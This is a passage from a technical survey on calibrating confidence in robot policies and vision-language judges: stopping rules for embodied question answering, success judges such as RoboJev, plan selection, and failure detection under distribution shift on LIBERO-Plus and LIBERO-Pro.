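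Nearly every judge did worse when the view hid something important. On the same moments, GPT-6.1 Sol's score fell from 0.56 with a good view to 0.49 with a reduced one, and RynnValue-4B, a specialized model, fell from 0.57 to 0.45. When no view showed the task, most of the judges that compared pairs of images still reported progress. None of the 27 judges had a way to report that the evidence was insufficient.

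Extra cameras helped most of the models that accept several views:

| Judge | One camera | Several cameras |
|---|---|---|
| Robo-Dopamine-GRM-3B | 0.384 | 0.483 |
| Robo-Dopamine-GRM-2.0-4B | 0.483 | 0.569 |
| SOLE-R1-8B | 0.506 | 0.548 |
| Flora-Rewarder-27B | 0.541 | 0.524 |

Flora-Rewarder, the exception, received all the views tiled into one image. The other three models have a separate input for each camera, as do two larger Robo-Dopamine models that also improved. All five did better with a poor main view and two other views than with a good view alone.

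Liang and colleagues also found that using a different camera as the main view changed the verdict more often than running the same input again. Agreement between repeated runs can therefore make a judge look more reliable than it is, because the runs don't show how much the verdict depends on the camera's position.

### Exploring until the robot has seen enough

A mobile robot can get a second view by moving. In embodied question answering, a robot explores an unfamiliar building to answer a question such as "Is the dishwasher open?" and has to decide when to stop. If the VLM is too confident about uninformative views, the robot stops early and often answers wrongly, whereas too little confidence in good views keeps it exploring after it has found the answer.

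Ren, Clark and colleagues (2024) found both problems in *Explore until Confident*. Their VLM, Prismatic, is several generations old, so the stopping rule is now of more interest than the accuracy figures. When the robot faced a blank wall, the VLM often still gave one answer a high probability, so a rule that stopped the robot as soon as the entropy of the answers was low stopped it too early. They also tried a relevance score like the one in *CommCP*, which measures the VLM's confidence that the current view is enough to answer the question. Stopping when this score was high avoided many blank walls, but the robot then explored for too long.

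Their solution combines the two numbers. For each view and each possible answer, the rule amounts to computing

Evidence against an answer = relevance × (1 − probability of the answer)

The robot rules out an answer when this number exceeds a threshold, and stops when only one answer is left. For example, with a threshold of 0.5:

| View | Relevance | Probability of "open" | Evidence against "open" | Evidence against "closed" |
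|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blank wall | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.003 | 0.048 |
| Dishwasher | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.81 | 0.09 |

The VLM assigns very high confidence to "open" when the robot faces the wall, but that view's relevance is too low to rule out any answer. The view of the dishwasher rules out "open", and the robot stops. Because the robot never reconsiders an answer once it is ruled out, a single misleading view can permanently exclude the right one.

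Ren and colleagues set the threshold by conformal prediction on 300 labelled questions and tested the rule on 200 others, in simulations built from scans of real buildings. The robot needed 71% of the permitted steps to answer 58% of the questions correctly, compared with 85% of the steps when it used the relevance score alone. Even with all the permitted steps, it answered only about 60% correctly, largely because the VLM gave wrong answers when the relevant object was in view, which a better stopping rule can't correct. Fine-tuning the VLM on questions from the same collection helped more, raising accuracy from 56% to 68%.

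This method needs token probabilities, which many commercial models do not provide. *Efficient EQA* (Cheng, Li and colleagues, 2024) instead uses several answers from GPT-4o about where to explore next, each with a stated confidence. The software scales the confidences to add up to 1, then adds the confidences of answers with the same meaning. If the answers are "A, 60%; B, 30%; A, 30%", direction A gets 0.75 and B gets 0.25.

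In their system, EfficientEQA, these confidences only guide exploration. The decision to stop depends on a smaller model, BLIP, which scores how well each image matches the question. The robot stops when an image's score is more than three standard deviations above the average so far, but never before the tenth step. GPT-4o then answers from the five best-matching images.

On 100 questions without answer choices, EfficientEQA averaged 30.2 steps and scored 54.3 out of 100 for its answers. Ren and colleagues' system averaged 38.9 steps and scored 39.0. The stated confidences probably don't explain this gain. When Cheng and colleagues added stated confidence to Ren and colleagues' system and changed nothing else, its score fell slightly, to 36.5. EfficientEQA also used a stronger VLM and answered from several images.

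Its stopping rule could fail on the mug, because a picture of a mug on a shelf matches the question well even if the gripper hides the edge. In *Memory-Centric Embodied Question Answer*, Zhai, Gao and colleagues (2025) instead have the VLM state its confidence, given the current view and stored descriptions of earlier ones. The robot stops when the stated confidence exceeds a threshold. This method suits questions that no single view can answer, such as whether the sofas in two rooms are the same colour. But it depends on the stated confidence being meaningful, which was often not the case for open models.

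Miscalibration also affects where a robot goes. Frahm, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *Prune-Then-Plan*, found that robots often moved back and forth when a VLM chose their next destination at every step. The destinations are frontiers, places where the explored area borders on the unexplored. Their method uses the VLM only to reject bad ones:

1. The VLM gives each frontier a probability, and the software divides it by the highest probability at that step.
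2. The software looks up how often frontiers that people had labelled as bad scored at least as high. It had about 5,500 labelled frontiers to draw on, of which about 3,600 were bad.
3. It rejects frontiers whose scores are typical of bad ones.
4. The robot goes to the nearest remaining frontier.

Suppose the VLM gives three frontiers probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, so their scores are 1, 0.5 and 0.17. Almost no bad frontiers score as high as the first, 20% score as high as the second, and 70% score as high as the third. At the researchers' setting, the limits for the three frontiers are 17%, 25% and 50%. Only the third frontier exceeds its limit, so the robot rejects it and goes to the nearer of the other two, even if the VLM gave the farther one a higher probability.

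On 184 questions from the OpenEQA benchmark, this raised the answer score to 34.3, from 29.2 when the VLM chose the destination. The robot also moved more smoothly, with its average turn between steps falling from 70 to 46 degrees. The gain was smaller on 1,787 questions from EXPRESS-Bench, from 37.8 to 39.5. Always going to the nearest frontier, without using the VLM, scored 36.9 there. The method doesn't change the decision to stop, so a robot would still need a separate rule for that.

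### RoboJev, a success judge that needs one pass

In October 2026, Chen, an independent researcher, released RoboJev, a 27-billion-parameter model that judges whether a robot's attempt succeeded. Chen fine-tuned an existing VLM, JEV-27B-VL, on 52,598 recorded attempts. RoboJev writes no explanation. The software reads the scores z for the tokens "true" and "false" and computes

P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(z_true − z_false + b) / T))

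The correction b is about −0.0002, so nearly all the recalibration comes from the temperature, T = 0.9. If the score for "true" is 2 higher than the score for "false", the recalibrated probability of success is 0.90, compared with 0.88 at a temperature of 1.

Chen tested RoboJev on 268 held-out attempts by the SO-101, a robot arm that also appears in the training data, and on 459 attempts from labs and robots that weren't in the fine-tuning data.

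| | RoboJev, same robot | Original model, same robot | RoboJev, unseen labs and robots | Original model, unseen labs and robots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.993 | 0.979 | 0.890 | 0.900 |
| Balanced accuracy | 95.2% | 88.1% | 78.2% | 79.4% |

Fine-tuning improved the judge on the familiar robot but had no measurable benefit on unseen labs and robots, where the 0.01 difference in AUROC is small enough to be due to chance.

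RoboJev's probabilities also became less reliable there. Its expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 0.032 to 0.148, and its probabilities were often too low. They were still informative, with a Brier score of 0.162, better than the 0.245 a constant forecast would have scored. A developer could use RoboJev to rank attempts in a new lab, but should collect some labelled attempts there before choosing a threshold.

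Part of the drop may come from missing views. On the familiar robot, RoboJev received final frames from two extra cameras, but on the unseen labs and robots it received only the main camera's frames. The original model also did worse there, and these results can't separate the effects of fewer cameras and unfamiliar surroundings. The evidence also comes from a single author, who had looked at the test sets during development. Chen has published the individual predictions, so others can check the calculations.

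Frames from earlier in the attempt helped too. With only the final frame, RoboJev's AUROC on the unseen labs and robots was 0.776 instead of 0.890. Even ten frames and extra cameras don't always show whether the attempt succeeded. When one person labelled 200 videos from public robot datasets, the outcome was unclear in 65. RoboJev judged 93% of the other 135 correctly, but that figure doesn't measure how it handles the unclear ones.

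Chen also asked four current proprietary models to state a probability of success, and their answers were much more useful than those of the open VLMs in earlier studies. With four frames per attempt, GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 had AUROCs of 0.978 to 0.989 on the familiar robot and 0.861 to 0.869 on the unseen labs and robots, while the token probabilities of JEV-27B-VL reached 0.983 and 0.880. Stated confidence can rank robot attempts almost as well as token probabilities from a strong open model. Chen didn't compare either method with repeated sampling.

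The software reads RoboJev's probability directly, so repeated sampling would add nothing, but changing the input could provide more information. Ten frames can miss a brief event, such as the mug tipping over and the gripper catching it, and a second set taken between the first ten might show it. The software could also reword the instruction, though Chen didn't test this. RoboJev takes about 0.26 seconds per judgment on one H100 processor, so judging five versions of the input in sequence would take about 1.3 seconds and cost about a tenth of a cent in computing time.

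### What repeated judgments add

Sampling is more useful when a judge reasons before it answers. Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, had a model analyse two attempts at a task and score each from 1 to 20. Instead of keeping only the score that the model writes, their software averages all 20 possible scores, weighted by their token probabilities. It then averages over K repeated judgments:

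Score = (1 / K) Σₖ Σ_g pₖ(g) × g

Here pₖ(g) is the probability of score g in judgment k.

In coding tasks, Gemini 2.5 Flash had to give a correct solution a higher score than a wrong one. Its accuracy rose from 74.7% with one judgment to 77.5% with 16, and the early repetitions helped most. A single judgment with weighted scores was as accurate as the average of 16 written scores, partly because written scores often tie. With one judgment per solution, 27% of the pairs had equal written scores.

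In one case, two solutions had database queries that ran faster than the original, but only one included a proper check that the results were the same. The weighted score favoured the solution with the check in 77 of 100 judgments. Repeating the judgment helps in such a case because most judgments are right and the wrong ones vary. Kwok and colleagues point out that averaging K judgments reduces the variance in proportion to 1/K but leaves the bias unchanged.

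Asking different questions helped more than repeating one. The researchers asked separately whether a solution met the requirements, whether its output had the right format and whether there were signs of errors. Combining the three gave an accuracy of 78.3%, 1.9 points more than the best single question. A robot could similarly ask whether the mug is upright, whether the gripper has let go and whether the whole base is on the shelf, though answering the last question would still require a view of the edge.

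On 500 pairs of robot videos, a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model used weighted scores and eight judgments to choose the attempt that had made more progress. It was right 87.4% of the time, compared with 70.8% when it used ordinary written scores. Because the weighting changed as well, this comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from repeating the judgments. In the coding tests, weighting accounted for much of the benefit.

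Kwok and colleagues also report a rank correlation of 0.966 between estimated progress and elapsed time on robot videos. This is weak evidence that the judge tracks progress on the task. Liang and colleagues note that estimates based only on elapsed time, ignoring the video, would score a perfect 1, and that many judges keep raising their estimates after a robot has undone its own work.

Several models can also check one another. To label training videos for RoboJev, Chen kept only those for which GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol both gave a probability of at least 0.9 or both gave at most 0.1. If Claude Opus 5.5 had also judged a video and disagreed, Chen left it out. Chen warns that this may not remove errors the models share. For example, if all three saw a mug only from the front, they would lack the same information about it.

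### Choosing between plans before the robot moves

A VLM can also judge what a robot is about to do. Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *When to Act, Ask, or Learn*, use one to choose between a policy's sampled plans:

1. The policy generates ten plans from the current image.
2. A world model, a network that predicts future images, simulates the result of each plan.
3. A VLM describes each result in words, and the software merges descriptions with the same meaning.
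4. Another VLM gives each description a probability of matching the user's instruction. It can also choose "none of the above".
5. The software keeps every option whose probability exceeds a threshold, which the researchers set from 80 labelled examples.

If one plan's result remains, the robot carries out that plan. If several options remain, it asks the user what they meant. If only "none of the above" remains, it asks a person to take over and uses the corrections to improve the policy.

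Plans that grasp a cup from different sides have a large spread, but the descriptions of their results may match. The software then treats the plans as one option, and the robot doesn't need help.

The VLM was often overconfident when the instruction was ambiguous. Suppose a user asks for a block to go in the hole "on my dominant-hand side", and all ten plans put it in the right-hand hole. Asked directly, the VLM was almost certain that these plans were correct, although the user might be left-handed. Yuan and colleagues therefore have it first list what the user might mean and then judge the options under each meaning:

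P(option) = Σ P(meaning) × P(option | meaning)

If the VLM assigns a 10% probability to the user being left-handed, "none of the above" now gets about 10%. Asking the model to reason step by step worked less well because it often led the robot to ask for clarification almost every time.

When a real robot had to put a cup in one of two bins, choosing plans without calibration raised the success rate by 45 percentage points for clear instructions and 15 points for ambiguous ones. Calibration and clarifying questions added another 15 points for ambiguous instructions. This gain was only three more successes in 20 attempts, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

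The robot also needed less help than one that asked for it when several policies disagreed. People intervened in 6% of the steps on the cup task and 5% on a task with a block, compared with 16% and 26% under the disagreement method. Each clarifying question counted as one step.

The method assumes that the descriptions match what would happen. If the world model wrongly predicts that the mug will end up fully on the shelf, the VLM that chooses the plan cannot detect the error, because it receives only the text. The same world model is used for all ten plans, so all ten descriptions can contain the same error.

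### Rewarding only confident progress

Developers can also use a judge's verdicts as rewards when they train a policy. The policy then learns to repeat any behavior that the judge wrongly accepts. If the judge accepts mugs that hang over the edge of a shelf, the reward won't train the policy to push them further onto it.

*RARM* (2026) describes a small reward model designed to prevent such errors by withholding rewards when its confidence is low. It estimates the robot's progress by comparing short clips of the current attempt with one successful demonstration. The policy receives a reward only if confidence in the match is high and the robot has made progress. In simulated and real tasks, this worked better than rewards from a VLM or from raw similarity to the demonstration. Removing parts of the method showed that the confidence requirement mattered.

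Confidence in *RARM* measures how well a clip matches the demonstration, and Liang and colleagues point out that nobody has tested it against what the camera shows. If the gripper hid the edge of the shelf in both the demonstration and the attempt, an attempt that leaves the mug hanging could match the demonstration almost perfectly and earn the full reward.

Liang and colleagues found that current judges are better suited to choosing between finished attempts than to giving rewards throughout training. The best judges gave the most complete attempt at a task the highest final score at least three quarters of the time, while random choice would pick it less than half the time. But none of the judges reliably lowered its score when a robot undid its own progress, and many failed to detect when a robot put an object in the wrong place. A policy trained on these scores could learn to make both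 mistakes.

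## New objects, lighting and camera viewpoints

Developers usually test a confidence score in the conditions for which they tuned the model. In someone's home, the light may be dimmer, the mugs may look different, and the camera may be at a different angle. This kind of distribution shift raises three separate questions: whether accuracy falls, whether confidence falls with it, and whether the score still ranks failures below successes.

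Suppose dim light cuts a robot's success rate from 90% to 60%. If the confidence score drops from 0.9 to 0.6 for every attempt, it is still calibrated, but it can't show which attempts will fail. If the score is instead 0.95 for attempts that succeed and 0.9 for attempts that fail, it ranks them perfectly but is far too high on average.

### A VLM in the dark

In *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So*, Ferdous (2026) measured all three with 100 photographs of food. Qwen2-VL, a two-billion-parameter model, had to choose the right dish from four options. Ferdous damaged the photographs in six ways, each at three strengths, and compared the model's stated confidence with the average probability of the tokens in its answer. The table gives four of the conditions.

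| Photographs | Accuracy | AUROC, stated confidence | AUROC, token probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% of normal brightness | 92% | 0.61 | 0.92 |
| 15% of normal brightness | 22% | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| Strong glare | 87% | 0.69 | 0.91 |
| Strong motion blur | 93% | 0.57 | 0.96 |

Accuracy on undamaged photographs was 99%. At 30% brightness it was slightly lower, and the token probability still ranked errors well, although that result is based on about eight wrong answers. At 15% brightness, with some added noise, the model did no better than guessing. Yet its stated confidence was only 0.03 lower than on undamaged photographs and its token probability only 0.06 lower, and neither score ranked errors well. SmolVLM, a model of similar size, also failed on the darkest photographs, where its accuracy fell from 97% to 42% and its token probability had an AUROC of 0.54.

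Recalibrating on undamaged photographs made calibration worse on the darkest ones. On the undamaged photographs, the model typically stated a confidence of 0.90 but was right 99% of the time, so the best-fitting temperature was 0.5. This doubled the log odds, raising 0.90 to 0.99, and cut the expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.090 to 0.002. On the darkest photographs, the same correction raised a stated confidence of 0.87 to about 0.98, and the ECE rose from 0.65 to 0.76.

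Ferdous didn't sample repeated answers. But the token probability still averaged about 0.83 in the darkest photographs, so repeated answers would probably have agreed fairly often while being wrong. Ferdous recommends checking image quality before the VLM receives the image. A robot's software can measure brightness without a confidence score.

### Stated confidence on corrupted images

Borszukovszki, de Jong and Valdenegro-Toro (2025), in *Know What You do Not Know*, found a similar pattern in the proprietary models GPT-4 Vision, Gemini Pro Vision and Claude 3 Opus. They asked the models 36 everyday questions and 29 deliberately difficult ones about photographs degraded by noise, blur or compression at five strengths. Each model stated its confidence in each answer.

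On everyday questions, accuracy fell slightly as the damage increased, while average confidence stayed about the same. On difficult questions, the gap between confidence and accuracy widened clearly with all three kinds of damage. In one example, GPT-4 Vision correctly reported a tag on a sheep's ear with 95% confidence. After the researchers added noise, it said there was nothing unusual on the sheep, again with 95% confidence.

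GPT-4 Vision had the lowest ECE of the three models. It refused to answer difficult questions more often than the others, and the researchers left refusals out of both accuracy and ECE, so its low ECE may come partly from skipping images it couldn't interpret. A robot would benefit from such refusals, because it can look again or switch on a light. But a model can achieve a low ECE by answering only the easiest questions, so a fair comparison has to include the share of questions answered.

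The researchers also asked the models for 95% confidence ranges in 13 counting tasks, such as counting the birds in a flock. The ranges usually contained the right number less than a quarter of the time. Damage to the image made no consistent difference, because the ranges were already much too narrow for undamaged photographs.

The samples were small. With 36 questions and an accuracy of 80%, the standard error is about 7 percentage points. The models are also several generations old, and newer ones may start from better calibration. Xuan and colleagues measured an ECE of 0.05 for o3 on a set of expert-level image questions, compared with 0.32 for GPT-4.1. Moving the text of the questions into the images noticeably reduced even o3's accuracy and calibration, though they didn't test damaged images.

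### How LIBERO-Plus and LIBERO-Pro alter a task

Robot policies have their own tests of distribution shift. LIBERO-Plus, which Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) introduced in *LIBERO-Plus*, alters the simulated household tasks of LIBERO in seven ways. *DIVA* (2026) gives the number of altered versions of each kind, 10,030 in total:

| Change | What differs from the original task | Versions |
|---|---|---|
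| Layout | Extra objects, or the target object in another place | 1,525 |
| Camera | Position, angle or field of view of the external camera | 1,599 |
| Lighting | Brightness, direction, colour or shadows | 1,142 |
| Background | Surfaces of the table and the room | 1,076 |
| Sensor noise | Blur or distorted colours in the images | 1,601 |
| Robot start | Initial pose of the arm | 1,550 |
| Wording | The instruction, with the task unchanged | 1,537 |

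In the standard test, the policy trains only on demonstrations of the original tasks and attempts each altered version once.

LIBERO-Pro varies four things: the objects, their positions, the wording of the instruction (which it calls a "semantic" change) and the task itself. According to *Continuous Reasoning for Vision-Language-Action* (2026), the official test has 20 attempts at each of ten tasks for every combination of task set and type of change. *LIBERO-PRO* (2025) argues that success rates above 90% on the original tasks largely reflect memorized movements.

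The next table gives success rates on LIBERO-Plus, in percent. The first three rows come from Fei and colleagues. The last is a newer policy, ABot-M0, from *RoboSeed* (2026).

| Policy | Original | Layout | Camera | Lighting | Background | Noise | Robot start | Wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 77 | 32 | 1 | 4 | 25 | 19 | 4 | 27 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97 | 77 | 60 | 86 | 92 | 77 | 37 | 82 |
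| OpenVLA-OFT without wrist camera | 95 | 72 | 17 | 68 | 93 | 51 | 44 | 73 |
| ABot-M0 | 97 | 79 | 66 | 95 | 94 | 90 | 61 | 84 |

Newer policies can largely handle changes in lighting and background, but camera changes are still difficult. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports a success rate of 87.8% across all versions, but only 60.9% with a changed camera and 58.4% with a changed layout.

Fei and colleagues also found evidence of memorization. Several policies succeeded only slightly less often when the researchers added distracting objects, but much less often when they moved the target. In another test, they changed the instruction from picking up the alphabet soup to picking up the tomato sauce, which was in the same scene. Success fell almost to zero, and the policies tended to carry out the original task instead. On one of the four task sets, OpenVLA-OFT did about as well with no instruction as it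 did with the original instructions.

### Harmless and harmful novelty

A new condition is harmless if the robot still succeeds and harmful if it makes the robot fail. The same change can be harmless to one policy and harmful to another. In the table above, ABot-M0 succeeds 95% of the time under altered lighting, while OpenVLA succeeds 4% of the time. Whether a scene is novel depends on the training data, but whether the novelty is harmful also depends on how the policy responds to it.

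The wrist camera explains part of this difference. When Fei and colleagues blacked out the external camera's image but left the wrist camera working, three policies still succeeded in 43 to 67% of attempts. With both images black, success was close to zero. Changes in lighting mostly affect the external view, so a policy can often rely on its wrist camera when the external image becomes unfamiliar.

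An alarm for unfamiliar images doesn't distinguish changes that make a policy fail from changes that barely affect it. *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes a policy whose success rate fell by 1.6 percentage points, to about 87%, when the lighting changed, and by 78.8 points, to about 10%, when the camera moved. If a robot with this policy stopped at every unfamiliar image, it would stop needlessly in about 87% of attempts with altered lighting, but in only about 10% of those with a moved camera.

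### How samples can share a misreading

Sampling detects a harmful shift only if it affects the samples differently. Each method keeps something fixed across samples, and if the shift causes an error in that fixed part, the samples can all give the same wrong answer.

Repeated answers all depend on the same image. Altering that image helps only if the change happens to correct what is wrong with it. Brightening a dark photograph might do so, but blurring a picture taken from a displaced camera doesn't restore the original viewpoint.

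A prompt ensemble changes only the instruction. If a policy ignores the instruction, as OpenVLA-OFT seems to on some tasks, rewording it has little effect on the action or the token probabilities. A policy can also be too sensitive to rewording. Römer and colleagues found that LIBERO-Plus's rewordings cut SmolVLA's success rate from 79% to 6%. For such a policy, paraphrases can be a distribution shift, and low confidence may reflect the paraphrases rather than the scene. The paraphrases in Zollo and Zemel's prompt ensemble were simpler than many of the rewordings in LIBERO-Plus, so their effect may be smaller.

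Sampled actions come from the same policy weights, so they can share the same error. If a policy has memorized where the mug stood in its training data and someone moves the mug 10 cm to the left, all the sampled plans may send the gripper to the old position, and successive plans may keep sending it there. Fine-tuned copies of the policy may have memorized that position too, because they are usually trained on the same demonstrations.

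Repeated verdicts from a success judge share their camera views, and missing views may be one reason why RoboJev did worse on unseen robots.

### The prompt ensemble and VLAConf on altered tasks

Huang and colleagues tested the prompt ensemble and VLAConf, their familiarity score, on both benchmarks. The table shows results for OpenVLA-OFT halfway through each attempt, averaged over the kinds of change. Their version of OpenVLA-OFT succeeded less often than the one Fei and colleagues tested, especially when the camera viewpoint changed.

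| Benchmark | Method | Success rate | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Plus | Prompt ensemble | 34% | 0.036 | 0.175 |
| LIBERO-Plus | VLAConf | 34% | 0.031 | 0.033 |
| LIBERO-Pro | Prompt ensemble | 51% | 0.026 | 0.165 |
| LIBERO-Pro | VLAConf | 50% | 0.030 | 0.045 |

The two methods have similar calibration errors, but VLAConf's Brier scores are several times lower. Taken at face value, this means VLAConf separated successes from failures much better.

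However, the low ECEs don't show that calibration transfers to new conditions. Before the test, Huang and colleagues refitted both scores to labelled successes and failures from each altered set of tasks. Consider a prompt ensemble that had learned on the original tasks to give every attempt a confidence of 0.78, which was the success rate there. Without refitting, its ECE on LIBERO-Plus would have been 0.78 − 0.34 = 0.44, and its Brier score would have been

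0.34 × (1 − 0.78)² + 0.66 × 0.78² ≈ 0.42

This example is extreme, because real scores may fall somewhat when the scene changes. But without labelled attempts from the new conditions, calibration could be much worse than the table suggests.

VLAConf's low Brier scores may also be misleading because, as on the original tasks, the step number at the halfway point can help reveal the outcome. VLAConf's Brier score was 0.107 on the original tasks but 0.033 on LIBERO-Plus, and it would be surprising if prediction really became easier in unfamiliar conditions. A plausible explanation is that the policy failed more often on LIBERO-Plus, which produced more long failed attempts that the step number could help identify. Huang and colleagues didn't report results for a version without the step number on the altered tasks.

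The scores from before the first movement don't have this problem. For each kind of change in LIBERO-Plus, the next table compares them with a constant forecast equal to the success rate.

| Change | Success rate | Brier, constant forecast | Brier, prompt ensemble | Brier, VLAConf |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layout | 49% | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.242 |
| Camera | 3% | 0.033 | 0.035 | 0.031 |
| Lighting | 35% | 0.229 | 0.227 | 0.232 |
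| Background | 50% | 0.250 | 0.249 | 0.251 |
| Sensor noise | 17% | 0.142 | 0.143 | 0.142 |
| Robot start | 12% | 0.105 | 0.105 | 0.109 |
| Wording | 71% | 0.205 | 0.205 | 0.204 |

Neither method was noticeably better than the constant forecast for any type of change. The largest difference was VLAConf's small lead on layout changes, and VLAConf was slightly worse than the constant forecast on lighting. The very low Brier scores for camera changes only reflect how rarely the policy succeeded, as do those for LIBERO-Pro's changes to the task itself, where the success rate was 2%.

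Huang and colleagues also found overconfident failures when they used VLAConf with a stronger policy, π₀.₅. After changes to the wording in LIBERO-Pro, π₀.₅ succeeded in 96.6% of attempts. Halfway through an attempt, VLAConf had a low Brier score of 0.034 but a negative log-likelihood (NLL) of 0.94. A constant forecast of 0.966 would have had an NLL of about 0.15.

These numbers fit a score that gives nearly every attempt a confidence of almost exactly 1. Each success then adds almost nothing to the Brier score and each failure adds 1, so the result equals the failure rate, 0.034. Dividing the NLL by the failure rate gives 0.94 / 0.034 ≈ 28 per failure, which corresponds to a predicted failure probability of about one in a trillion. A robot that used this score to decide when to call for help would have missed nearly all these failures.

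Huang and colleagues also report a high NLL for lighting changes, where π₀.₅ succeeded in 96% of attempts, and attribute it to a small number of overconfident failures. In both cases, most attempts succeed despite the novelty, so the rare failures are easy to overlook unless the evaluation includes NLL or AUROC.

### Velocity-field disagreement as an alarm

Römer and colleagues ran a stricter test with velocity-field disagreement (VFD), which compares two fine-tuned copies of a policy as they generate an action. They set each alarm threshold using only successful attempts at the original tasks and then applied it to altered tasks without refitting:

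1. The robot completes 20 successful attempts at each original task.
2. The software records the highest score in each attempt.
3. It sets the threshold at the level that 90% of these maximum scores stay below.
4. In the test, it raises an alarm the first time the score exceeds the threshold.

If conditions stayed the same, about 10% of successful attempts should trigger an alarm.

The researchers compared VFD with action-chunk entropy (ACE) and statistical temporal action consistency (STAC), which both sample plans from one policy. They also included two novelty detectors, which measure how unfamiliar the policy's internal features are. The first, logpZO, trains a flow-matching model to turn random noise into features from the training data, then runs it backwards to turn features into noise. Unfamiliar features produce unusually large noise values. The second, RND-OE, trains a network to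 copy the outputs of a fixed random network on the training data. The copy should be inaccurate only for unfamiliar features.

Römer and colleagues tested the SmolVLA policy in 1,800 attempts at altered versions of ten long LIBERO-Plus tasks. They left out changes in wording because the policy almost always failed on those. It succeeded in about 49% of the other attempts. VFD had the highest balanced accuracy, 79%, followed by ACE with 75%, STAC with 70%, logpZO with 68% and RND-OE with 67%.

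Applying the average detection and false-alarm rates to 100 attempts, of which 49 succeed, gives roughly these numbers of alarms:

| Method | Alarms in 51 failures | Alarms in 49 successes |
|---|---|---|
| VFD | 47 | 17 |
| ACE | 38 | 12 |
| STAC | 33 | 12 |
| logpZO | 50 | 31 |
| RND-OE | 50 | 32 |

The novelty detectors flagged almost every failure, but also nearly two thirds of the successes. They responded to harmless as well as harmful novelty. VFD flagged almost as many failures with about half as many false alarms. This supports the idea that two policies can agree about what to do in an unfamiliar scene if the unfamiliar part doesn't matter for the task.

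Across the three test environments, VFD left 81% of successful attempts unflagged, compared with 58% for logpZO and 54% for RND-OE. One environment, a simulation in which the robot pushes a T-shaped block, had no distribution shift, and all three methods left 86 to 89% of successes unflagged there. VFD's rate was 66% on LIBERO-Plus and 87% on a real robot. The 66% figure is the better guide for a robot whose surroundings may change in many ways.

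A threshold can also fail to transfer. On the unshifted block task, the five methods flagged 3 to 14% of successes as failures, not far from the intended 10%. On LIBERO-Plus, they flagged 25 to 65%. The policies and tasks also differed, so the shift may not explain the whole increase.

VFD had the most trouble with camera changes. It flagged 90% of failures but also 46% of successes, and its balanced accuracy of 72% was slightly below ACE's 73%. When the layout changed, it flagged 86% of failures and only 23% of successes. Moving the camera changes the whole image, so the two copies may compute somewhat different movements even when either movement would work.

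Even VFD would raise mostly false alarms if a policy nearly always succeeded despite the novelty. With altered lighting, VFD flagged 94% of failures and 34% of successes. If these rates also held for a policy that succeeds in 95 of 100 attempts under altered lighting, as ABot-M0 does, VFD would raise about five correct alarms and 32 false ones.

### Added objects on a real robot

In Römer and colleagues' real-robot test, the unfamiliar background objects included fruit and a pan. VFD's balanced accuracy was 73% overall, but its performance varied between tasks:

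| Task | Failures that VFD flagged | Successes that VFD left unflagged |
|---|---|---|
| Putting a bowl on a plate | 86% | 71% |
| Stacking a bowl on three others | 64% | 99% |
| Putting a Lego brick in a drawer and closing it | 30% | 90% |

On the drawer task, VFD missed more than two thirds of the failures, and its balanced accuracy was 60%, compared with 71% for logpZO. These differences are uncertain because there were only about 50 attempts per task.

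The methods that sample plans from a single policy did much worse on the real robot than in simulation. ACE flagged 22% of failures and STAC only 4%. STAC's balanced accuracy was 43%, below chance, because it flagged successes more often than failures. In many failures, the policy's own plans must have been fairly consistent. VFD flagged 60% of all failures, so the second copy often disagreed with those plans. This is the clearest evidence so far that, under a distribution shift, comparing weights can reveal errors that repeated sampling misses.

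Novelty detectors did raise alarms sooner. On the real robot, their correct alarms came after about 15% of the length of the longest attempt, compared with 51% for VFD. On a measure that rewards early alarms, logpZO scored 0.64 and VFD scored 0.58. An unfamiliar pan is visible from the start, whereas the two copies may not disagree until the robot approaches the bowl.

Römer and colleagues tested changes in wording separately. They reworded each instruction to differ more and more from the original, for example changing "put both moka pots on the stove" to "move the two moka pots onto the cooktop". VFD tended to rise as success fell, more consistently than the other measures, so it responds to unfamiliar language as well as to unfamiliar images.

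### Results by type of change

The table below summarizes these results. Percentages are balanced accuracies for detecting failures of SmolVLA on LIBERO-Plus, where 50% is chance. Decimals are AUROCs. "No gain" means that, after recalibration on the altered tasks, the Brier score before the first movement was about the same as a constant forecast's. Results for stated confidence and token probability come from VLMs that answered questions about photographs. Empty cells mark combinations that none of these studies tested. The table omits Lee and Har's test of weight perturbation because its average AUROC covers several kinds of change together.

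| Method | Layout | Camera | Lighting | Background | Noise or blur | Robot start | Wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-consistency | | | | | | | |
| Semantic entropy | | | | | | | |
| Blurred images with reworded questions | | | | | | | |
| Prompt ensemble | No gain | No gain | No gain | No gain | No gain | No gain | No gain |
| ACE | 74% | 73% | 76% | 74% | 74% | 76% | |
| STAC | 70% | 68% | 69% | 68% | 67% | 70% | |
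| VFD | 81% | 72% | 80% | 77% | 80% | 78% | Rises as success falls |
| logpZO | 74% | 65% | 64% | 66% | 66% | 74% | |
| RND-OE | 71% | 61% | 64% | 66% | 66% | 72% | |
| VLAConf | Little gain | No gain | No gain | No gain | No gain | No gain | No gain |
| Stated confidence | | Too few errors to judge (tilted images) | Stays high in severe darkness | | Stays high as accuracy falls | | |
| P(true) | | | | | | | |
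| Token probability | | Too few errors to judge (tilted images) | 0.92 in dim light, 0.62 in severe darkness | | 0.96 with motion blur | | |

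## Turning a score into a decision during a task

Suppose a robot is about to pick up a wine glass and its confidence score is 0.85. Before the robot can act on this number, its software usually does three things:

1. It converts the score into a probability of success, using the outcomes of earlier attempts.
2. It compares the probability with a threshold.
3. It has the robot continue, look again, ask a person or stop.

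Some methods skip the first step and set a threshold on the raw score.

### Recalibrating the score

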